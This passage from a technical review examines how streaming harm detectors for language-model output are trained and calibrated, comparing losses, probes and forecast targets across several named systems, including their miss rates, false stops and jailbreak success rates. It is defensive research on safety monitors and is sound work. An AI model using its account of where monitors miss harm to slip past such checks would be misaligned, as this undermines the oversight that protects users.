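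A simpler repair is to leave the training alone and fit isotonic regression to the same expert sample afterwards. Random flips preserve the order of the scores, so with enough examples the regression can undo their effect on the scores without estimating r0 and r1. Neither method can repair errors that depend on content unless the developer estimates error rates or fits corrections separately for each kind of text. Copied labels need a different treatment because their error rate depends on how far the token is from the onset.

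The measured gains from relabeling come from changing a whole procedure at once, so it is hard to tell how much a given error rate harms a detector. A controlled experiment would start with carefully checked labels, flip known shares of them, train a detector on each version and test all the detectors on clean data. At r0 = 0.1 and r1 = 0.2, scores on the clean test set should run from about 0.1 to 0.8. A wider range would suggest that the detector was overconfident, perhaps because it had memorised individual labels. Moving the onset labels by one or two sentences in the same way would show how many tokens early or late the gate stops.

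## Training a detector to judge partial responses

A detector trained only on finished responses can do badly on unfinished ones, even if every training label is correct. Li and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning language models of three sizes on whole responses from FineHarm, then testing each model on finished responses and on every prefix. At each size, they also trained the Streaming Content Monitor, a detector designed for prefixes. The figures below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses.

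| Parameters | Trained and tested on whole responses | Same detector on prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74% | 88.77% | 95.64% |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19% | 87.79% | 97.91% |
| 7 billion | 92.75% | 78.60% | 97.45% |

The ordinary detector lost 14 points at 7 billion parameters. Its recall on harmful responses rose from 92.3% to 98.4%, but its precision fell from 91.6% to 67.9% because it flagged more than a third of benign responses. The gate in the prefix tests counted flagged tokens. Li and colleagues chose the best threshold between 1 and 10 on validation data, but the gate still couldn't filter out the false flags.

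A likely reason is that training on whole responses uses only the score at the last token. The loss does not constrain earlier scores, for example at token 30 of 100, where the text may break off mid-phrase.

Checking every prefix can raise or lower F1. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors on finished responses and in a streaming test where a single flagged token counts as a stop. On responses to WildGuard prompts, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.41 in the streaming test for T5, a small language model, but rose from 0.48 to 0.56 for Llama Guard 3. A detector that misses many unsafe responses gets more chances to catch them when it checks every token, and the additional catches can outweigh the extra false stops.

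### Training with a label for every token

The Streaming Content Monitor has two scorers during training. One scores each token using the prompt and the text up to that token, and the other scores the whole response at its last token. Both use the same language model, so training the second scorer also changes the internal representations that the first uses. Li and colleagues remove the whole-response scorer before deployment.

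The loss has three parts:

loss = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_response + β × L_logic.

L_token is the log loss of the token scores against FineHarm's word labels, and L_response is the log loss of the whole-response score against the response label. The constants α and β set the balance between the parts. L_logic penalises a contradiction in which the detector judges the response harmful but none of its tokens harmful. If R is the whole-response score and M is the highest token score,

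L_logic = −ln(1 − R + R × M).

Suppose R is 0.9. If the highest token score, M, is 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.28, or 1.27. If M is 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. Li and colleagues also want every token in a benign response to score as benign, but this formula does little to enforce that, because the penalty is only 0.01 when R is 0.1 and M is 0.9. The detector has to learn this from the token labels, which mark every word of a benign response as harmless.

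The results of removing L_logic are consistent with this one-sided penalty. At 7 billion parameters, the monitor without L_logic caught 92.4% of harmful responses and flagged 0.7% of benign ones. With L_logic, it caught 97.2% and flagged 2.3%, and macro F1 rose from 96.13% to 97.45%. If 1% of responses are unsafe, L_logic adds about 15 false stops per 1,000 responses and prevents about half a miss, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than about 31 times as bad as a false stop. Lowering the threshold might have had a similar effect. At 1.5 billion parameters, however, L_logic reduced both misses and false flags, which changing the threshold alone can't do.

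At 7 billion parameters, the monitor beat the detector that read whole responses, but that detector scored more than five points below its own 1.5-billion-parameter version, perhaps because the training settings suited it poorly. At the two smaller sizes, the whole-response detector did slightly better than the monitor.

The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within their first 10% of tokens and over 80% within their first 30%. The average stopping point of 18% covers only harmful responses, since the monitor has to read benign ones to the end. In a harmful response of average length, that point is in the fourth sentence, probably after the harm has begun, so the early stops aren't evidence that the monitor can detect harm before it appears.

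These results also come from a test set that was labelled automatically in the same way as the training data. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter monitor on three other sets of responses. Its F1 on harmful responses ranged from 59.8% to 83.4% on those sets, compared with 97.2% on FineHarm.

The monitor's token scores estimate the chance that the current token is a noun, verb or adjective marked in FineHarm, and the monitor did mostly stop at verbs and nouns. The scores aren't present-risk probabilities, because FineHarm's word labels don't match present risk. The L_logic penalty distorts the scores further by raising the highest one in any response that looks harmful overall. To get a present-risk score, a developer would have to change the labels and drop the penalty, or recalibrate the output on labeled prefixes.

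### Learning from one label per response

The simplest way to train on response-level labels is to copy each response's label to all of its tokens and average the log loss over them. This gives harmless openings scores that are too high as estimates of present risk.

ShieldHead is an early probe that tried to correct the copied labels during training. It reads the last layer of the model writing the response. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, keep a prototype for each class, which is a running average of the activations of the tokens that the probe most confidently assigns to that class. They compare each token with the two prototypes and adjust its label:

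new label = m × old label + (1 − m) × prototype score.

The value of m falls from 0.98 to 0.5 during training. Suppose the word "the" appears in an unsafe response and starts with a label of 1. If its activations give it a prototype score of 0.3, one update with m = 0.5 lowers the label to 0.65, and a second lowers it to 0.475.

Xuan and colleagues tested the token scores on 30 prompt-response pairs that two people had labeled by hand. ShieldHead had an F1 of 84.7% and an accuracy of 78.0%. About 65% of the tokens were unsafe, so flagging every token would have given an F1 of 79% and an accuracy of 65%. The annotators marked every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe, whereas in training the prototypes can lower the label of a neutral word wherever it occurs.

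ShieldHead's scores need recalibration too. The adjusted labels depend on the probe's own confident predictions, so fitting those labels perfectly wouldn't make the scores match how often prefixes are unsafe.

### Giving suspicious tokens more weight

Another approach keeps the response label but lets some tokens count more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe trained this way on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The training process first smooths the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. It then weights the loss at token t by

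w_t = e^(z_t / τ) / sum of e^(z / τ) over all positions in the response,

where z_t is the averaged logit and τ is a temperature. A low τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and a very high one makes the weights equal. Anthropic used τ = 1.

*SingProbe Technical Report* describes a similar loss that uses probabilities in place of logits:

w_t = e^(β × p_t / T) / sum of e^(β × p / T) over all positions in the response.

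Here p_t is the sigmoid of the logit and T is another temperature. The factor β is the standard deviation of the scores across the training batch divided by a constant, with a maximum of 1. When all scores are similar, β is close to 0 and every token gets nearly the same weight.

The following table applies these weights to the pesticide response, treating each sentence as one token. The response label is "unsafe", and the probe already gives the two harmless sentences low scores. For SingProbe, the example assumes that T = 0.2 and that the scores vary enough for β to reach 1.

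| | Sentence 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Log loss against "unsafe" | 3.05 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Uniform weight | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* weight | 0.3% | 0.8% | 41.8% | 15.4% | 41.8% |
| SingProbe weight | 0.6% | 0.9% | 39.8% | 18.8% | 39.8% |

With uniform weights, the average loss is 1.15, and 90% of it comes from the first two sentences. The probe scored those sentences correctly, but training on this loss would raise their scores. With the *Constitutional Classifiers++* weights, the loss is 0.18, and only 14% of it comes from those two sentences.

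In a safe response, the same weights penalize false alarms. If 99 positions have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 3, that one position gets 80% of the weight. This weighting suits a streaming gate, because a single high score can stop a safe response.

Anthropic tested its design on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. It set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it the most, to about 1.4%.

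Anthropic also tried using the highest score so far as the prediction at each token. This is closer to what the gate does, since the prediction can't fall once it has risen. But each prediction then depends on a single token, so training adjusts the probe through very few positions. To avoid this problem, a second version moved gradually from ordinary scores to the highest score during training, but both versions did worse than smoothing and weighting.

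The Sing Team objects to the *Constitutional Classifiers++* loss because high scores are mostly accidental at the start of training. Suppose an untrained probe gives the first farming sentence a logit of 2 and the other four sentences 0. The *Constitutional Classifiers++* formula puts 65% of the weight on the farming sentence, and training on the "unsafe" label raises its score further. If β is 0.25 at this stage, the SingProbe formula with T = 0.2 puts 29% of the weight on that sentence. Once training has separated the scores, β rises and the two formulas can behave similarly, as in the table.

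### What weighting does to the probabilities

Ordinary log loss encourages scores that match frequencies, but unequal weights change the frequencies that the detector learns. Take all the training responses that share an opening, and let a be the share that end unsafe. Let w_unsafe be the average weight of the opening in the unsafe responses and w_safe its average weight in the safe ones. If the weights stay fixed, the loss is lowest when the score for the opening has odds of

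[a / (1 − a)] × (w_unsafe / w_safe).

Suppose 40% of responses with the pesticide opening end unsafe. With equal weights, the score is 0.4. Under the *Constitutional Classifiers++* loss, the two opening sentences together get about 1.1% of the weight in an unsafe response and 40% in a safe five-sentence response whose scores are all equal. The odds are therefore 2/3 × 0.011/0.4, which gives a score of about 0.02. That is much too low as a forecast but close to the correct present risk of 0.

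The weights distort the score when a passage is ambiguous. Suppose a sentence is unsafe in half of the responses that contain it. In the safe responses, it gets 80% of the weight because it is the most suspicious sentence. In the unsafe ones, it gets only 20% because there is clearer harm elsewhere. The score that minimises the loss is then 0.2, although the real risk is 0.5, so a gate with a threshold of 0.3 would let the sentence through. SingProbe's loss has the same problem whenever β is above 0.

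Even uniform averaging of token losses can distort a forecast, because each token's weight is 1 divided by the length of the response. In FineHarm, responses to harmful prompts average 416 words when harmful and 163 when benign. If half of the responses with a given opening are harmful and the lengths match these averages, the odds of harm for that opening become 163/416, which gives a score of 0.28 instead of 0.5. Summing the losses would remove this distortion, but long responses would then dominate training.

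So none of these scores is a reliable present-risk probability without recalibration. Uniform training comes close to a forecast if safe and unsafe responses have similar lengths and the training data resembles live traffic. The deployed probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also needs recalibration because its scores are distributed somewhat differently from those in training. It replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

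Anthropic didn't need to recalibrate, because it set its thresholds by refusal rate. The Sing Team used a threshold of 0.5 when its probe monitored freely written responses, but with a version of the probe adjusted for this purpose, which it called a "bias-calibrated checkpoint". The adjustment was probably a constant added to the logit, which can't correct for weights that vary with the content.

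### How Kelp models risk over time

Kelp combines a new loss with a memory that carries evidence from one token to the next. The memory is a list of numbers. At each token, the probe calculates a candidate for each number from the writing model's current activations and the old memory, and then mixes the two:

new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × candidate.

The gate value g lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the current token and the old memory. If the old number is 0.1 and the candidate is 0.9, the new number is 0.74 when g is 0.8 and 0.18 when g is 0.1. The memory can therefore change at once on strong evidence but changes slowly on weak evidence. The starting memory comes from a summary of the user's prompt.

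These are the equations of a gated recurrent unit, a standard component of neural networks, with one added step that extends the latest change slightly further in the same direction. In use, Li, Wu and colleagues extend it by 1/2,048 of its size, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.74 becomes a rise to 0.7403. Such a small change is unlikely to matter much, though they describe it as anticipating rising risk.

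Kelp's loss combines response-level labels with an assumption about how responses unfold. It labels the first ten tokens of every response safe and gives the last ten the response's own label. The tokens in between have no label, but two penalties shape their scores. One penalises any change in score from one token to the next, which favours long stretches with a constant score. The other is meant to penalise falls in the score, because once a prefix is unsafe, every longer prefix is unsafe too. The formula printed in the paper penalises rises instead, unless it applies to the logit for "safe", so anyone rebuilding Kelp would need to check the sign.

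In the 100-token pesticide response, tokens 1 to 10 are labeled "safe" and tokens 91 to 100 are labeled "unsafe". The real onset is token 41, but nothing in the loss marks it. The penalty for change depends on the total rise in the score, so it is the same whether the score jumps at token 20, 41 or 80, or climbs slowly from token 11 to token 90. The probe has to find the onset from the activations and from what it has learned on other responses. The "safe" label on the first ten tokens is also wrong whenever a response is harmful from its first sentence, which is common in safety datasets.

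Li, Wu and colleagues tested the two parts of Kelp separately, starting from a simple probe trained on the last token. They measured F1 scores on responses to WildGuard prompts.

| Probe | Score at the last token | Any token can trigger a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.241 | 0.498 |
| With Kelp's memory | 0.843 | 0.509 |
| With Kelp's loss | 0.667 | 0.412 |
| With both | 0.846 | 0.833 |

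The memory alone made the probe good at judging finished responses but barely improved the streaming result. Li and colleagues found the same mismatch in separate detectors, and adding labels for early tokens largely removed it. The loss alone made the streaming result worse. On another dataset, S-Eval, the memory alone reached 0.901 in the streaming test and adding the loss raised this only to 0.925, so the benefit of the loss varies greatly with the data.

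How well a probe works also depends on which model wrote its training responses. Li, Wu and colleagues collected 268,000 labeled prompt-response pairs, with responses from ten language models, so that they could train and test each probe on text from the model it monitors. A probe for Qwen3-8B did almost as well when trained on responses from the closely related Qwen3-14B as on Qwen3-8B's own. It did notably worse when trained on responses from Llama 3.1, especially in streaming. Mixing responses from several other models narrowed the gap, which helps developers who don't yet have labeled responses from a new model.

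Kelp's scores are closest to probabilities at the end of a response, where the log loss compares them with the response label, but the penalty for change still pulls these final scores towards the low scores at the start. Scores in the middle depend largely on the assumed shape, so an operator can't read a score of 0.5 at token 50 as a 50% chance that the prefix is unsafe. The first scores will be low however dangerous the request is, so they are useless as forecasts.

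### Four losses on the same probe

The original studies used different models, data and tests, so their results don't show which loss is best. In *SingProbe Technical Report*, the Sing Team trained four probes with the same design on the same data, using activations from Ling-3.0-flash, and changed only the training method. The first two columns of figures average the results on three test sets. The last two give the token-level AUC on the manually verified core of SingStreamBench and on its larger version.

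| Training method | Response-level AUC | Token-level AUC | Core set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.974 | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 0.988 | 0.948 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.909 | 0.898 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.929 |

Weighting the loss helped the probe locate harm. With uniform training, the probe ranked a safe token above an unsafe one in 7.7% of pairs, and each of the two weighted losses reduced this to 5.2%. Training on onset labels might do better, but the comparison didn't include it.

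The two weighted losses are nearly tied. SingProbe's loss did better on the small core set, and the *Constitutional Classifiers++* loss on the larger set. The Sing Team reports no margin of error for these figures. SingProbe led more clearly in a separate test on eight sets of finished responses, with an average F1 of 0.873, against 0.865 for the *Constitutional Classifiers++* loss, 0.863 for Kelp and 0.854 for uniform training. The delayed weighting may help more with classifying a response than with locating the harm in it.

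Kelp's high response-level AUC and low token-level AUC are consistent with a loss that labels the two ends of each response without specifying the onset. But the comparison is probably unfair to the full Kelp method. All four probes used SingProbe's design, so the comparison tested Kelp's loss without Kelp's memory, and in Li, Wu and colleagues' tests the loss did badly on WildGuard without that memory. Similarly, Anthropic designed its loss for a linear probe on every layer, while SingProbe reads three layers and includes an attention block.

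The Sing Team ran all four versions itself and knew its own method best. No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison. The AUCs also don't show which loss gives the best probabilities.

### Reading features from an existing detector

Fang and colleagues argue that a detector trained on finished responses already contains the information a streaming detector needs, because it has to detect the harmful parts along the way to classify the whole response. Their method, NExT-Guard, extracts this information from the detector's internal activations. Unlike the probes above, NExT-Guard normally uses a separate detector, so the operator still has to run a second model.

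The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any given token. Each position in the list is called a feature, and a feature often responds to a recognisable concept, such as violence. Fang and colleagues collect safe and unsafe examples with response-level labels and record the highest value that each feature reaches in each example. They then score each feature:

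s = (average in unsafe examples − average in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

If a feature averages 2.0 in unsafe examples and 0.2 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5, its score is (2.0 − 0.2)/(1.0 + 0.5), or 1.2. NExT-Guard keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. During streaming, it multiplies each feature's value at the current token by its score and adds up the results, so a value of 1.5 for this feature adds 1.8 to the total. NExT-Guard stops the response when the total passes a threshold.

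This method avoids copying an "unsafe" label to every token. A feature that responds to ordinary farming text will be about equally active in safe and unsafe examples, so its score will be near zero. But a feature that responds to a dangerous topic, even in harmless text, can still score highly if the topic is more common in unsafe examples. The examples also include the user's prompt, so the method may select features that respond to a dangerous request rather than to the answer.

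NExT-Guard averaged 84.3% F1 on three sets of responses. The best streaming detector trained in the usual way, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, averaged 77.0%, and the detector whose activations NExT-Guard uses averaged 77.7%. Almost all of the advantage came from one of the three sets.

| Response dataset | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8% | 63.7% |
| BeaverTails | 81.2% | 84.6% |
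| Aegis2.0 | 82.9% | 82.7% |

Without SafeRLHF, Qwen3Guard-Stream would be ahead by 1.6 points. Fang and colleagues chose features using examples from the training portions of existing safety datasets. If these included SafeRLHF, the method may have adapted to that dataset's criteria for unsafe content. In a separate timing study, they found that NExT-Guard stopped closer to human-marked onsets than two trained detectors did.

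The method that Fang and colleagues call training-free needs no token labels and no retraining of the detector, but it does need response labels to select the features and a trained autoencoder. They propose using publicly available autoencoders, but in describing their experiments they mention training one on Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model for complete texts. The choice of layer also matters, as features from layer 9 gave F1 scores about 20 points lower than features from layer 18.

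The method also worked on ordinary Qwen3-8B, with F1 scores between 80% and 85% using middle or late layers. This suggests that much of the useful information comes from general language training rather than from training as a safety detector. An operator could then apply the same idea to the model writing the response, if a suitable autoencoder exists for it.

NExT-Guard's total has no fixed upper limit, so it can't be a probability. Fang and colleagues also tried a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, which does output a probability for each token. But to train it, they labeled a token in an unsafe example as unsafe if any of just three features was active. The output therefore estimates how likely one of those features is to be active in an unsafe example, which may differ from the chance that the prefix is unsafe.

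Platt scaling or isotonic regression could convert either output into a present-risk probability, but both need prefixes with onset labels, even if the detector was trained without them. The same applies to the weighted probes and Kelp. A developer could collect about a thousand responses, mark each onset, and use a few prefixes from different points in each response. Using every token would produce far more examples but little more information, because neighbouring prefixes are almost identical. For the same reason, all prefixes of one response should go into the same set, either calibration or test. If they are split between the two, the scores will look better calibrated than they are.

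## Training a detector to forecast how a response will end

To get training targets for forecast scores, a developer can have the writing model finish the same prefix many times and count how many of the finished responses are unsafe. The developer doesn't need to know where any response became unsafe.

### Counting how the same opening ends

The developer cuts a response off after some token, samples several continuations of this prefix from a language model, and has a judge, usually another detector, label each completed response. The share labeled unsafe becomes the training target for that prefix.

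Suppose the developer cuts the pesticide response after its second sentence and collects 16 continuations. Four of them explain how to harm someone, and the other 12 discuss only farming and safe storage. The target is 4/16, or 0.25, and the detector trains on it as a soft label with the usual log loss.

The target is only an estimate of the real risk p. With N continuations, its standard error is

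√(p × (1 − p) / N).

With N = 16 continuations, the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.108 when the true risk is 0.25 and 0.125 when it is 0.5, where the error is largest. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. Small risks are often estimated as zero, since a prefix with a true risk of 1% has an 85% chance of producing no unsafe continuation among 16. These errors largely average out in training, because the detector learns from many similar prefixes whose targets are right on average.

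Copying a response's label to all of its prefixes estimates each prefix's risk from a single continuation, which gives a standard error of 0.5 when the risk is 0.5. Sampling several continuations per prefix reduces this error. It also removes the distortion that copied labels cause when harmful responses are longer than harmless ones, because a shared opening gets about the same target whichever response it came from.

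Averaging over continuations doesn't remove the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe endings, completely harmless openings get an average target of 0.05. The method also takes a lot of compute. Sampling 16 continuations at every token of the pesticide response requires 1,600 continuations, though sampling only at the end of each of the first four sentences reduces this to 64.

### How Qwen3Guard-Stream turns continuations into onset labels

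*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using continuations to locate onsets rather than to train forecasts. The procedure takes responses already labeled "unsafe" or "controversial" and tests the prefix ending at each token in two ways.

- Several different language models continue the prefix, and the version of Qwen3Guard for complete texts judges the results. At least 85% of the completed responses must be unsafe or controversial.
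- A large general-purpose model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads the prefix alone, with instructions to judge the text as it stands and not to predict what comes next. It must also call the prefix unsafe.

The onset is the first token that passes both tests. That token and all later ones get the response's original label, and all earlier tokens count as safe. The Qwen Team chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.

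Each test covers a weakness of the other. Every continuation of an already unsafe prefix is unsafe, so the share would be 100% if the judge made no mistakes. A share well below 85% is therefore good evidence that the onset hasn't happened yet, even if the second model labels the prefix unsafe. But a high share doesn't prove that the prefix is unsafe, because some models, given a dangerous request, complete almost any opening harmfully, which is why the Qwen Team added the second test.

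A detector trained on these labels estimates present risk, because the rule discards the fractions once it has found the onset. A prefix that leads to a bad ending 60% of the time gets the same "safe" label as one that never does.

### StreamGuard keeps the fractions

StreamGuard (Kavumba and colleagues, April 2026) uses the fraction of unsafe continuations itself as the target for each prefix. Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models each write four continuations. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard for complete texts classifies them, and "controversial" counts as unsafe. At the last token the response is complete, so the target is the dataset's own label.

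The next table compares the two kinds of target for the pesticide response, assuming that the prompt is suspicious and the models usually comply.

| | Sentence 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe continuations | 5 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | – |
| Is the prefix itself unsafe? | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream's label | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
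| StreamGuard's target | 0.31 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard one token at a time and counted a stop when two scores in a row were unsafe. The F1 column below shows the average F1 over six sets of responses. The misses come from the Qwen Team's 813 unsafe responses with onset labels, and the false positives come from harmless XSTest responses that resemble unsafe ones.

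| Detector | Average F1 | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, strict | 81.0% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | 80.4% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard on Llama 3 8B | 81.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard on Llama 3 1B | 80.2% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| StreamGuard on Gemma 3 1B | 81.3% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| StreamGuard on Gemma 3 0.3B | 75.3% | 4.8% | 11.6% |

The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard beat the Qwen detector of the same size by 1.5 points of F1 and the smaller Qwen detector by only 0.9 points. Compared with the same-size detector, it missed fewer unsafe responses without producing more false positives. Kavumba and colleagues also report F1 scores of 97.5% for StreamGuard and 95.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 responses, but these scores give no information beyond the miss rates because every response in that test is unsafe. A detector that flagged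 everything would score 100%.

It isn't clear that forecasting caused the improvement. The detectors have different base models and training data, and StreamGuard was trained on the official training portions of several benchmarks in the comparison, including WildGuard, BeaverTails and Aegis2.0. A better test would be to train the same base model twice on the same continuations, once with fractions and once with onset labels.

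The 813 responses also offer little opportunity to test forecasting, because in 91% of them the first sentence is already unsafe. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of the responses by the end of the first unsafe sentence, but this figure includes any stops before that sentence began, so it doesn't separate early warnings from ordinary detection.

### What transfers between model families

Kavumba and colleagues trained the two Gemma detectors on targets they had built for Llama 3, which splits text into different tokens. They converted each prefix back to text and attached its forecast to the matching position in Gemma's tokens. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma detector had a miss rate of 3.5% and a higher average F1 than the Llama detector of the same size. Gemma may be a better base model for this task, but the transfer clearly did little harm to performance.

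Kavumba and colleagues present this as an advantage over onset labels, which refer to a particular model's tokens. But an onset is also a position in the text, so a developer could convert it in the same way. A low miss rate can be misleading. The smallest Gemma detector missed slightly fewer unsafe responses than the 8-billion-parameter Llama detector, but it wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless ones.

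These results concern the model that reads the text. Kavumba and colleagues' experiments with the source of the continuations suggest that forecasts could become less accurate when a different model writes the text. When they took all the continuations from Llama 3 8B, the resulting detector missed 4.6% of the unsafe responses and had a false positive rate of 5.2%. When they took them all from Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 7.8% and 4.4%, so part of the difference is that the second detector was more permissive. With continuations from all four models, average F1 was about a point higher than with either one alone.

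They also replaced the average of the 16 judgments with the highest. Misses fell to 3.8%, but false positives rose to 6.8% and average F1 fell to 79.0%. This is unsurprising, because the highest judgment is "unsafe" if even one continuation is. A prefix with a real risk of 10% has an 81% chance of getting a target of 1, so the score no longer forecasts the risk.

The computation needed to make these targets was easier to reduce. StreamGuard did about as well with targets at every eighth token as at nearly every token, which cuts the number of continuations for a 500-token response from about 8,000 to about 1,000. Yu and colleagues, whose SentGuard scores the risk already present at the end of each sentence, object to token-level checks partly because many of the prefixes are incomplete. Placing forecast targets at sentence ends would avoid this problem and require even fewer continuations.

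### ProbGuard reads the words the model almost chose

Text shows only the tokens that a language model generated, not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives. *ProbGuard*, published in August 2026, describes a detector that uses those probabilities as well as the text.

Suppose the writing model gives "Farmers" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of the pesticide response and "Sorry" a probability of 0.4, and picks "Farmers". The text doesn't reveal that the model came close to refusing. ProbGuard's input does, because it is a weighted average of both words:

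z = 0.6 × e(Farmers) + 0.4 × e(Sorry).

Here e is an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside ProbGuard's base model, Qwen3-8B. The real calculation uses the 50 most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. ProbGuard first converts each candidate token to text and splits that text into tokens from its own vocabulary, so it can monitor models with other vocabularies. It needs the 50 probabilities from the monitored model, but not the model's internal activations.

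ProbGuard reads the user's prompt and one such average for every token so far. It is trained with log loss to predict the fraction of 16 continuations, each up to 512 tokens long, that are unsafe. The training prefixes were 5 to 15 tokens long. In the main test, ProbGuard and 13 other methods scored ten-token prefixes that three models wrote in response to 1,000 prompts from each of three datasets. These are four of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

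| Writing model and prompts | ProbGuard, Brier | Best baseline, Brier | ProbGuard, ECE | Best baseline, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PKU | 0.0141 | 0.1151 | 0.0249 | 0.0979 |
| Llama 3 8B, PKU | 0.0227 | 0.0881 | 0.0275 | 0.1075 |
| Llama 3 8B, S-Eval | 0.0690 | 0.1338 | 0.0989 | 0.0942 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PKU | 0.0043 | 0.0101 | 0.0070 | 0.0088 |

ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and prompt set, and the lowest ECE in eight. According to the abstract, it had the best calibration in all nine, but ShieldHead had a lower ECE for Llama 3 on S-Eval. For Qwen3-8B on PKU prompts, Qwen3Guard-Stream was the best baseline on both measures.

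### How much of ProbGuard's lead comes from its design

The comparison favours ProbGuard because no baseline trained on these fractions. Qwen3Guard-Stream estimates whether the prefix is already unsafe, and after ten tokens it usually isn't. If 60% of a prefix's continuations are unsafe, the correct present-risk score may still be 0, but its squared error on this test would be 0.36. Linear probes did even worse, with a Brier score of 0.55 for Qwen3-8B on PKU prompts, where a constant score of 0.5 would get at most 0.25.

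*ProbGuard* makes a fairer comparison in a smaller experiment, where it trains a detector on the same targets but gives it ordinary text instead of probabilities.

| Writing model, PKU prompts | Text, Brier | Probabilities, Brier | Text, ECE | Probabilities, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0159 | 0.0141 | 0.0179 | 0.0249 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0286 | 0.0227 | 0.0409 | 0.0275 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0055 | 0.0043 | 0.0058 | 0.0070 |

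For Qwen3-8B, moving from Qwen3Guard-Stream to the text version lowered the Brier score by 0.099, and adding the probabilities lowered it by another 0.002. The text version had a better ECE than the version with probabilities for two of the three models that wrote the responses. Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from training on the right target, although *ProbGuard* credits its calibration to the probabilities. The probabilities helped most with Llama 3, perhaps because both versions were trained on Qwen3-8B's responses and an unfamiliar model's probabilities indicate how likely it is to refuse.

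The results are also limited because CalibEval, a judge that ProbGuard's developers trained, produced the target fractions for both training and testing. On responses from the PKU dataset, CalibEval agreed with the dataset's labels 94.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe responses. By the same labels, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 41.4% of safe responses, probably because it applied a stricter policy. At those error rates, a prefix with a real risk of 0.25 would get an average target of 0.28 from CalibEval and 0.56 from GPT-5. ProbGuard is therefore calibrated to CalibEval's standard of harm, and an operator with a different policy would have to check the calibration again.

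Sampling error makes ProbGuard look slightly worse than it is. Even a perfect forecast of the true risk p would differ from a fraction estimated from 16 continuations, which adds p × (1 − p) / 16 to the Brier score. This is at most 0.0156, when p is 0.5, but the actual amount must be smaller because ProbGuard's whole score is only 0.0141. In the same setting, fractions from 16 continuations typically differed by 0.071 from fractions based on 128. Squaring this gives about 0.005, so roughly a third of ProbGuard's Brier score may be sampling error. The error affects every method equally, so it can't explain the gap between ProbGuard and the baselines, but it could hide or exaggerate small differences such as the 0.002 between the two inputs.

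### The missing results on harmless prompts

All 3,000 of ProbGuard's training prompts were harmful. The test prompts came from the same three datasets, and *ProbGuard* doesn't report what share was harmless, separate results for the harmless prompts, or a false stop rate. A detector could be well calibrated on harmful requests and still give ordinary ones a score of 0.1 because it never trained on any. A gate with a threshold of 0.1 would then stop the responses to those requests.

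The tests against jailbreaks don't fill this gap, because every prompt was harmful and a detector that stopped every response would have blocked every attack. When ProbGuard checked the first ten tokens, an average of 0.75% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded, compared with 2.42% for Llama Guard 3, the best baseline. Without any defence, about 46% succeeded. The remaining responses were probably refusals or harmless answers, and the results don't show how many of these ProbGuard would also have stopped.

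ProbGuard's evidence also covers only the first 20 tokens of a response, which is the first sentence in the pesticide example. Its Brier score improved slightly between 5 and 20 tokens, from 0.0174 to 0.0157, but a streaming gate also needs accurate scores at token 200. The targets may also miss harm that appears very late, because the continuations end after 512 tokens, while an average harmful response in FineHarm has 416 words, or about 555 tokens.

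### Predicting the rest before deciding to stop

FreoStream instead uses a prediction to cancel a stop. Wang and colleagues use a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream to score every token. When it flags one, a second copy of the model with extra trained weights writes a short summary of how the response will probably continue, reasons about the prefix and summary together, and gives its own verdict. FreoStream stops the response only if both verdicts are unsafe.

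To create training examples, Wang and colleagues cut responses at random points and had GPT-4o write the summary and the reasoning from the prefix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each summary with the real continuation, and they dropped examples where the two matched poorly. This removes bad predictions, but also many prefixes whose endings are hard to predict, so the second model trains on few of them.

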